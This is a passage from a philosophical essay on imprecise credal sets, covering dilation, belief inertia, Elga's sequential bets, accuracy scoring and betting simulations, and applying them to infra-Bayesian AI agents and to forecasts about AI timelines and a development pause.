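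These replies seem enough to defend the beliefs. They also mean that the width of a range cannot simply measure how little evidence the agent has, contrary to Walley's tentative suggestion, because the agent in the puzzle has both more evidence and a wider range after the toss.

Dilation can also give an agent reason to avoid free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a later decision for a sharp agent who maximizes expected utility. This result fails for some agents with credal sets. Suppose an agent follows maximin expected utility, choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across the credal set is highest. A bet on X wins $15 if X is true and loses $10 if it is false. Before the agent learns anything about X and Y, the expected gain is $2.50 under every member of the set, so it accepts. Once it learns whether "X if and only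 if Y" is true, the lowest expected gain is −$7.50 whichever answer it gets, so it refuses. The agent can foresee this, so it should be willing to pay almost $2.50 to avoid learning the answer.

### Belief inertia

Some credal sets prevent an agent from learning. One example is the set of fixed-bias coin functions from Jeffrey's reply to Good. Each member treats the tosses as independent, so conditioning on past tosses does not change x, its probability of heads on the next toss. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the members with x = 0 and x = 1 drop out because they gave that result probability 0, but every value in between remains. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Jeffrey did not recommend this set for learning about a coin.

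The members in this example are dogmatic, since each assigns probability 1 to a particular bias of the coin. Inertia can also occur when the evidence changes nearly all the members. Suppose the members' probabilities for H fill the whole range from 0 to 1, and every member assigns the evidence four times as high a probability if H is true as if H is false. Updating raises one member's probability for H from 0.01 to about 0.04, but it also raises another's from about 0.0025 to 0.01. Whenever one member moves away from a value, another moves to it, so the range stays the same.

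The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Walley's response that complete ignorance is a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions. Nearly empty priors can do better. Susanna Rinard went further, arguing that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief. But avoiding the full range is not enough. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, point out that a set ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 is also inert if the members at its two ends ignore all evidence about H.

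Walley's own remedy for coins, the imprecise beta model, limits how stubborn the members can be. (It is the two-outcome case of the model in his 1996 paper *Inferences from Multinomial Data*.) A beta prior has two positive parameters, a and b, and works as if the agent had already seen a heads and b tails. After h heads in n real tosses, it gives heads on the next toss probability

(a + h)/(a + b + n).

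Walley's set contains every beta prior for which a + b equals a fixed number s. Before any tosses, the probability of heads can be anything between 0 and 1, as in the inert set. But each prior has only as much weight as s tosses, so the observed tosses soon outweigh it. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads ranges from h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, 7 heads in 10 tosses give a range from 7/12 to 9/12, or about 0.58 to 0.75. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the range is about 0.69 to 0.71.

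A drawback of this model is that the agent has to choose s. With s = 1, the same 7 heads in 10 give a range from 0.64 to 0.73, and with s = 10 the range is 0.35 to 0.85. How much the agent learns from ten tosses therefore depends heavily on a number fixed before seeing any of them. An agent who claims to know nothing about the coin has in effect made an exact judgement about how fast to learn. The model also rules out some possibilities without evidence. Peden and colleagues note that, in sets like this one, every member assigns probability 1 to getting at least one head in an endless series of tosses.

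Another suggestion is to change the updating rule so that the agent also drops members that gave the evidence a very low probability. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, such a rule would remove the member of Jeffrey's set with x = 0.1. But the agent must then choose a cutoff, which raises the same difficulty as choosing s.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga's objection in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) is about choice. He imagines offering an agent two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other.

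| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain when p(H) = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 |

The agent knows that both bets will be offered, learns nothing about H between the offers, cares only about money, and values every dollar equally. A sharp agent accepts A if its credence in H is below 0.6 and accepts B if its credence is above 0.4, so every sharp agent takes at least one bet. Elga thinks any perfectly rational agent must take at least one, because refusing both leaves the agent $5 worse off than accepting both, whether or not H is true.

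Now suppose that the agent's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected gain from A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and from B it runs from −$7.50 to $10. Levi's and Walley's rules both make each bet optional, so the agent may refuse A and then refuse B. Elga looked for a rule that forbids this while leaving B optional for an agent who is facing B alone, and he rejected every candidate he could find:

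- **Bet by the midpoint of the range.** This agent treats its credence in H as 0.45 and takes at least one bet. But it must also value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and evidence too thin to justify an exact credence is also too thin to justify an exact price.
- **Narrow the range after each choice.** Refusing A shrinks the range to 0.6 to 0.8, so the agent accepts B. On this rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho must become more confident of rain, though the choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
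- **Plan ahead.** An agent who refuses A also forms a plan to take B, and must keep to it. Elga replies that after refusing A, the agent faces exactly the same possible gains and losses from B as someone who never heard of A. If money is all the agent cares about, what is permitted should be the same too.
- **Judge the sequence.** Each refusal is permissible on its own, but the pair is irrational. Elga gives the same reply, since the second refusal completes an irrational sequence for one agent and not for the other.

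In 2010 Elga counted maximin expected utility among the rules that can permit an agent to refuse both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he withdraws this and concedes that his argument fails against the rule if the agent looks ahead. If the agent accepts A, it will also accept B, because A alone has a lowest expected gain of −$5 while both together are worth $5 for certain. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, whose lowest expected gain is −$7.50. The choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so the agent accepts A. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich also argued that Elga's argument fails. But the same rule led an agent to pay to stay ignorant in the dilation example, a drawback Elga himself mentions.

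Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend the permissive rules, and argue that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. If the agent chooses a plan for both bets at the outset, Levi's and Walley's rules rule out refusing both, since accepting both is $5 better under every probability in the set. Of the three remaining plans, taking A alone is best if p(H) is below 0.4, taking both bets is best between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking B alone is best above 0.6. The agent can end up with neither bet only if it refuses A, intending to take B, and then considers B afresh. Elga thinks a rational agent may always reconsider like this. Defenders of resolute choice think an agent should sometimes carry out its plan anyway, because agents who do so satisfy their desires better.

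An agent who doubts its own resolve can simply accept A, since it then cannot end up with neither bet, whatever it does about B. The permissive rules allow an agent to reject both bets but never require it to. Elga objects that they allow this at all, and he admits that he has no further argument for someone who finds it acceptable. His argument may also prove too much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Bradley and Steele observe that similar reasoning would show that no two goods are ever incomparable. For example, a person who cannot rank two careers might swap the first for the second, and then the second for a slightly worse version of the first.

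Sarah Moss, Rinard and Rohan Sud have each proposed other decision rules. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Bradley (2019) argues that all three are hard to reconcile with an agent who consistently avoids ambiguous bets over time, although such caution is one of the main reasons for using credal sets.

The encyclopedia adds that credal sets could still be the right model of belief even if no good decision rule existed for them. That defense is less attractive for Jeffrey, because his argument from fragmentary preferences began with the idea that what matters about a belief is its role in guiding action.

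### Accuracy and performance

Another question is whether credal sets help an agent get closer to the truth. A common measure penalizes a sharp credence by its squared distance from the truth, so a credence of 0.8 in rain gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. This measure is strictly proper, meaning that someone with a given credence expects it to get a lower penalty than any other credence would. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no measure that grades credal sets with single numbers can be strictly proper.

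For example, suppose a measure grades sharp credences by their squared distance from the truth and gives the range from 0.3 to 0.6 a penalty of 0.25 if it rains. A sharp credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whether it rains or not. If the range's penalty in dry weather is 0.25 or more, the sharp credence is at least as accurate whatever happens. If that penalty is less than 0.25, someone with a credence of 0.5 must expect the range to do better than 0.5, so the measure is not strictly proper. Philosophers have since proposed weaker requirements, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a good theory of how to assess credal sets still needs work.

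In a more direct comparison, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) ran simulations in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* that tested a sharp Bayesian program called Stan against programs that used credal sets with nine decision rules. According to their summary of the work, *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a player in each game sees four new tosses of a coin and may then bet on the next one or abstain. A bet on heads amounts to paying a randomly chosen price δ, between 0 and 1, for a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands heads. A bet on tails amounts to paying 1 − δ for a ticket worth 1 if it lands tails. Each test consists of 1,000 games with one coin, whose chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the player remembers all the earlier tosses.

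Stan had the highest average profit across the games and coins. It consistently beat the other players on the strongly biased coins, and none beat it on the rest, though some matched it. It was also better at avoiding net losses, which is surprising because caution is supposed to be a strength of credal sets. The players that abstained gave up winnings that would have covered their later losses. Radzvilas and colleagues conclude that agents face an "ambiguity dilemma", in which a wider credal set represents ignorance better but leads to worse decisions in tasks like this one.

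In their follow-up study, Peden and colleagues consider a coin whose chance of heads is 0.9, with δ at 0.7 and 8 heads seen in 9 tosses. Stan's prior is the beta prior with a = b = 1, which is the equally weighted average of the fixed-bias functions in Jeffrey's set. After these tosses, Stan's probability for heads is 9/11, or about 0.82, so Stan correctly bets on heads. The other player starts with a set of beta priors running from a = 99 and b = 1 to a = 1 and b = 99, and after the same tosses its credence in heads still ranges from 0.08 to 0.98. Its decision rule adds 3/4 of a bet's highest expected gain to 1/4 of its lowest. The result is about 0.06 for heads and 0.39 for tails, so the player bets on tails, with a true expected loss of 0.2.

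The comparison favors Stan in two ways. First, if success means average profit over coins spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the best possible player is a sharp Bayesian whose prior is spread evenly over those coins. Stan's flat prior is close to that, so no rule could have done much better. Second, the rival set in the follow-up responds very slowly to evidence, because the priors at its ends carry the same weight as 100 tosses. After the same 9 tosses, Walley's model with s = 2 would give heads a probability range from 8/11 to 10/11, which is entirely above 0.7, so the player would bet on heads under any of the decision rules described here.

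Peden and colleagues accept that less divergent sets would do better, but say that such sets would represent the player's ignorance less well. Walley's set represents it no worse than theirs, at least for the first toss, because his starts with every probability between 0 and 1 while theirs starts with 0.01 to 0.99. Walley's agent does better because it fixes in advance how quickly it learns, although it has no evidence about the coin on which to base its choice of s.

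## Should AI agents, and people reasoning about AI risk, have sharp priors?

Walley's agent also assumes that the coin's bias never changes. If that is false, none of the priors in its set describes the coin. Designers of artificial agents face this problem all the time, because an agent in the real world is smaller than the world it is learning about. The designers want guarantees about how a program will behave, while someone deciding whether to support a pause in AI development wants to know what to believe, and the two questions can have different answers.

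### Agents smaller than their world

An environment is nonrealizable for a learner if it matches none of the hypotheses to which the learner gives positive probability. When it does match one, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that a Bayesian learner's predictions eventually come close to the truth, at least about what happens while the learner keeps to the same policy. There is no such guarantee in a nonrealizable environment.

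The 2025 exposition *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the danger with a learner that has the same flat prior as Stan. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, this probability converges to 1/2, the best description that a fixed bias allows. But suppose one head is followed by two tails, then four heads, eight tails and so on. After 1,023 tosses, the learner gives heads a probability of about 1/3, and the next 1,024 tosses all land heads. It needs 341 of them to get back to 1/2. By the end of that run, it gives heads about 2/3, and the next 2,048 tosses all land tails.

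The exposition argues that nonrealizable environments are unavoidable for AI. An agent cannot represent a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has, so it cannot exactly model a world that contains it, its own future modified self, or another agent that is modelling it. One commenter objected that the relevant difficulty is that of learning the whole class of hypotheses, not of computing each one. For example, a learner might need to determine whether a machine reports the size of a network's largest group of mutually connected points or of its largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, but one query about a fully connected network settles the question. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no class broad enough to include an exact description of the universe is likely to be learnable. This seems right, though the alternating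 coin example shows that a false hypothesis can still be good enough.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with such environments. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a credal set that describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open, and the agent chooses by maximin expected utility. The sets come from imprecise probability, Walley's field, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the decision rule in 1989. The exposition does not mention Jeffrey, and its sets resemble his only to a limited extent, because his represent gaps in a person's preferences, whereas these represent what a hypothesis leaves open.

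Suppose an agent is predicting a stream of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no law it can represent. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability functions on which the even bits are certain to be 0. The agent can get half of all the bits right by guessing 0 on the even ones. If it guesses the odd bits by a fixed rule, some function in the set makes every one of those guesses wrong, so its lowest expected score is 50%. If it instead tosses a fair coin for each odd bit, it expects to get half of them right whatever they are, and its expected score is 75%. No strategy can guarantee a higher expected score, because on one function in the set the odd bits are fair coin tosses.

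A sharp Bayesian could adopt that last function as its only hypothesis and would also expect to score 75%. But it would expect the same score from any way of guessing the odd bits, including a fixed rule that a hostile environment could exploit. The credal set gives the agent a reason to randomize. The 75% guarantee requires a coin that the environment can neither predict nor influence, and without one the guaranteed score falls to 50%.

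Kosoy and Appel measure learning by regret. An agent's regret on a hypothesis is the gap between the expected score it guarantees and the best it could have guaranteed if it had known the hypothesis from the start. Suppose an agent predicting a stream of bits knows only that either all the even-numbered bits or all the odd-numbered bits are 0. It can guess 0 in each half until a 1 appears there, then toss a coin for that half. Over 1,000 bits this guarantees an expected 749.5 correct guesses, against 750 for an agent that knew which half was all 0s. The regret is half a guess however long the stream is, so the regret per bit shrinks towards zero.

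More generally, if some family of policies can drive regret to zero on every hypothesis in a countable class, then so can any family that is optimal relative to a prior giving each hypothesis positive weight. This result reintroduces a sharp prior, as a distribution over credal sets, but the theory does not depend on it. A set of priors can replace it, and Kosoy and Appel's papers concentrate on bounds that hold for the worst hypothesis in a class, which need no prior over hypotheses.

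### What worst-case choice costs

The exposition's main argument against sharp priors is a betting game. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-no questions, each with a 1/2 probability that the answer is yes, and asks one of them. The player may refuse to bet, or may answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no effect on the truth, so betting looks favorable to him. But his planned answers to the two questions are both right only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega asks a question that he will get wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Any pair of planned answers has a negative expected payoff in the worst case, so she refuses to bet.

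The exposition calls this a Dutch book, but Bob wins a quarter of the rounds, so he is not certain to lose any given round. He could also refuse to bet if he treated the answer he was about to give as evidence that it was wrong. The exposition regards that as an odd causal structure, but the correlation is real when a predictor chooses the question. The game therefore shows that a Bayesian needs an unusual hypothesis to do well against Omega, not that every sharp prior fails. If the players could answer by tossing a coin that Omega cannot predict, betting would be worth 5 cents a round, and Ingrid would bet too.

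Maximin expected utility can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. In Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, suppose the agent wins $100 if the ball is yellow. If it is not yellow, the agent learns this and then bets $100 on red or on black. Planning to bet on black is equivalent to bet IV ("black or yellow"), and planning to bet on red is equivalent to bet III ("red or yellow"). Bet IV has the better worst case, as before, so the agent plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions each member of its set. The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3, so under maximin the agent bets on red instead.

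Kosoy and Appel avoid this by changing the update. Along with each function, the agent keeps the probability that the function gave to what the agent has observed, and the expected payoff under that function from the cases now ruled out. If a function gives black probability b, betting on black is worth 100b for the black balls plus 100(2/3 − b) for the yellow ones, which is always $66.70. Betting on red still has a worst case of $33.30, so the agent keeps to its plan. However, its state after learning depends on what it would have won if the ball had been yellow, which it knows did not happen. Elga would object to that, as he did to agents who stick to a plan. Utilities also enter into the update, so beliefs and values are no longer separable in the way that Levi wanted.

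Critics of maximin also object that if an agent's set is wide enough, every option could lead to catastrophe, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. This is true of a single wide set, but a prior over several hypotheses helps. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that anything might happen, on which every option guarantees 0, and weight 0.1 to one on which option A guarantees 0.8 and option B guarantees 0.3. The weighted values are 0.08 and 0.03, so the agent chooses A. The catastrophic hypothesis doesn't affect this choice, but only because it guarantees the same value for every option. If A's worst imaginable outcome were slightly worse than B's, that difference could determine the choice, however far-fetched the outcome was.

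An agent with limited computing power can still use sharp probabilities instead of credal sets. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns sharp probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. A coherent agent would have to assign probability 1 to the correct value of a very distant digit of pi, but a logical inductor can assign about 0.1 to each of the ten possibilities until it has had time to work out the answer. Its probabilities become coherent only in the limit. Before then they may be incoherent, as those of Garber's scientists would be if they were certain of a theory but not of everything it implied. The incoherence is limited, because no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the algorithm's prices while risking only a limited amount. A designer can therefore give up either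 coherence for a time or sharpness. Giving up sharpness is more attractive when the environment may react to the agent, because maximin then provides a guarantee that holds whatever the environment does.

### Should people act on a best guess?

In 2014 Nate Soares, a co-author of the work on logical induction, argued that people need only sharp probabilities. He reasoned that a Bayesian with limited powers already expects surprises, and therefore widens error bars, expects credences to "vary wildly over time", and puts a high value on finding new hypotheses. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when they think probabilities are unavailable. If Soares's Bayesian already does everything that advocates of Knightian uncertainty recommend, a separate kind of uncertainty adds nothing.

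Anthony DiGiovanni replied in January 2025, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, that it does not cover suspending judgement. His main example is a campaign to pause AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might hold back only the careful developers and let others get ahead. Someone who has weighed these possibilities may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe, yet not think the two equally likely. The difference shows when a little more evidence comes in. Suppose an open letter for a pause goes from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, and this multiplies the odds that a pause helps by 1.05 (a figure chosen for illustration). A sharp credence of 0.5 rises to 0.51, which favors a pause. A range from 0.3 to 0.7 becomes 0.31 to 0.71, which still favors neither side.

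Soares could answer that a credence of 0.51 hardly ever justifies a costly campaign, so the sharp Bayesian will usually do nothing too. The difference in behavior is then small in practice, though it remains when two options cost the same.

DiGiovanni's positive argument has three premises. The first is that credences are judgements of plausibility that people use as inputs to their decisions. The second is that the evidence and principles a person accepts sometimes fail to determine how to weigh conflicting considerations. The third is that picking one number in such cases adds something arbitrary that suspending judgement avoids. The first premise rules out defining beliefs by the preferences they explain, which is where Jeffrey's argument from fragmentary preferences began. The two views are related, but DiGiovanni derives the set of probabilities from gaps in judgement rather than in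 preference. DiGiovanni's references omit Jeffrey, Levi and Walley but include Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), whose title recalls Jeffrey's. Bradley proves there that incomplete comparisons of likelihood, if they meet certain conditions, correspond to a set of probability functions.

For the second premise, an appendix written mostly by Jesse Clifton argues that even an ideal reasoner might not find a unique prior. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. Spreading credence evenly over side lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is under half a metre. Spreading it evenly over face areas gives 1/4, and over volumes 1/8. Solomonoff induction, a common proposal in AI theory, gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express, but a program's length depends on the programming language. If several languages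 seem equally natural, Clifton suggests keeping a prior for each. One can resist this argument by holding that one description is more basic than the others, as side length perhaps is for cubes.

The third premise is easier to attack, because the ends of a range are arbitrary too. DiGiovanni accepts this but argues that choosing exact endpoints is only a way to write down a vague belief, whereas choosing a single credence means favoring some considerations for no reason. One commenter objected that everyone relies on intuition to some extent, even in expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, and that intuitions about a pause seem to be a much weaker version of the same thing. If so, there is no clear point at which people should start suspending judgement. DiGiovanni replied that ranges should be narrower where the evidence and principles are stronger, which is reasonable but leaves each person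 to choose the width.

A person might also put weights on the functions in the set and average them, as Good feared. DiGiovanni replies that the number someone would give if forced to choose need not be what that person believes. Jeffrey likewise treated such weights as preferences, not beliefs.

### The track record of precise forecasts

Carl Shulman, Gregory Lewis and Richard Chappell have defended best guesses on practical grounds. Shulman writes that "coarsening credences leads to worse decisions and predictions". DiGiovanni objects that "better" here usually means a higher expected value according to some sharp distribution, which assumes the point at issue. The coin games that suited Stan's flat prior give this objection some support.

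Lewis's argument does not have this weakness. Skilled forecasters of geopolitical events give exact probabilities and do better than chance, even on questions where one might have expected them to have no idea. Lewis infers that a similar process will give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do good. This follows only if the forecasters' skill carries over to such guesses. DiGiovanni doubts that it does for the distant future, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out.

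Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Exact forecasts on such questions are therefore easy to get as well as accurate. But Alexander says that how far this success extends to other questions, including conditional ones, is an open problem, and anyone deciding on a pause needs to know what would happen if there were one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitics, had underestimated it most. This is a reason to doubt that their skill carries over to AI, but not yet a reason to prefer ranges, because a range built from the same opinions might also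 have missed.

Other critics reject indeterminate beliefs because of the choices they permit. Andreas Mogensen compared giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to sick children. Bednets may increase population growth, with effects on resources, innovation and the long-run future that nobody can weigh. Some reasonable probability functions therefore favor one charity and some favor the other, so maximality permits giving to either. Chappell finds this absurd enough to refute the beliefs that lead to it. DiGiovanni replies that ordinary choices are unaffected, since no reasonable function makes it safe to wander blindly into a road, and that people can use other moral reasons when total consequences don't settle a choice. DiGiovanni also objects that changing one's beliefs because their practical results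 are unwelcome is motivated reasoning. This last objection, like the similar defense of credal sets against Elga, is hard to combine with Jeffrey's starting point.

### What does "35–65%" mean?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which predicted "a 35-65% chance" that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Levi's distinction, with one addition, gives three ways to read this range. Each author might have a sharp credence, with the range running from the lowest to the highest. Or the authors might share a credence that is either imprecise (sharp, but only roughly known) or indeterminate.

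The first reading is the most likely. The range comes just after a statement of what all the authors forecast for an earlier milestone, and the group's practice is for each author to forecast separately. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published that August, gives each author's full probability distribution for the arrival of AI that can replace a company's human programmers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Each had also weighted three forecasting methods and combined them into one distribution, which is the averaging that DiGiovanni thinks people may refuse to do. None of this suggests that any author suspended judgement.

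The reading matters for decisions such as whether to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if such AI arrives before 2028. An author with a credence of 0.65 should buy it, and one with a credence of 0.35 should not. Someone with a sharp credence that they know only roughly should also do one or the other, and could find out which by thinking harder. Someone whose credence is indeterminate over the whole range may do either under Levi's rule or Walley's, but must decline under maximin expected utility.

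The authors' forecasts have also changed a great deal, but instability is different from indeterminacy, since a person can have an exact credence on Monday and a very different one on Friday. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and Lifland and colleagues took this to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given under 4% to a speedup that large by November. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI or a similar turning point had moved from about 2050 to about 2030 during 2020. Soares's bounded Bayesian expects such swings.

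The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast is closer to what Jeffrey had in mind. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, the chance that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrives in 2027 is "under 50%", but not far under. If Mowshowitz has judged only that much, then on Jeffrey's account the belief state is the set of all probability functions that agree with that judgment. If Mowshowitz has an exact figure in mind but didn't state it, the credence is sharp. The post's practical advice is the same in both cases: a plan is bad if it would fail with superintelligence arriving in 2027, and also if it would fail with superintelligence arriving later.
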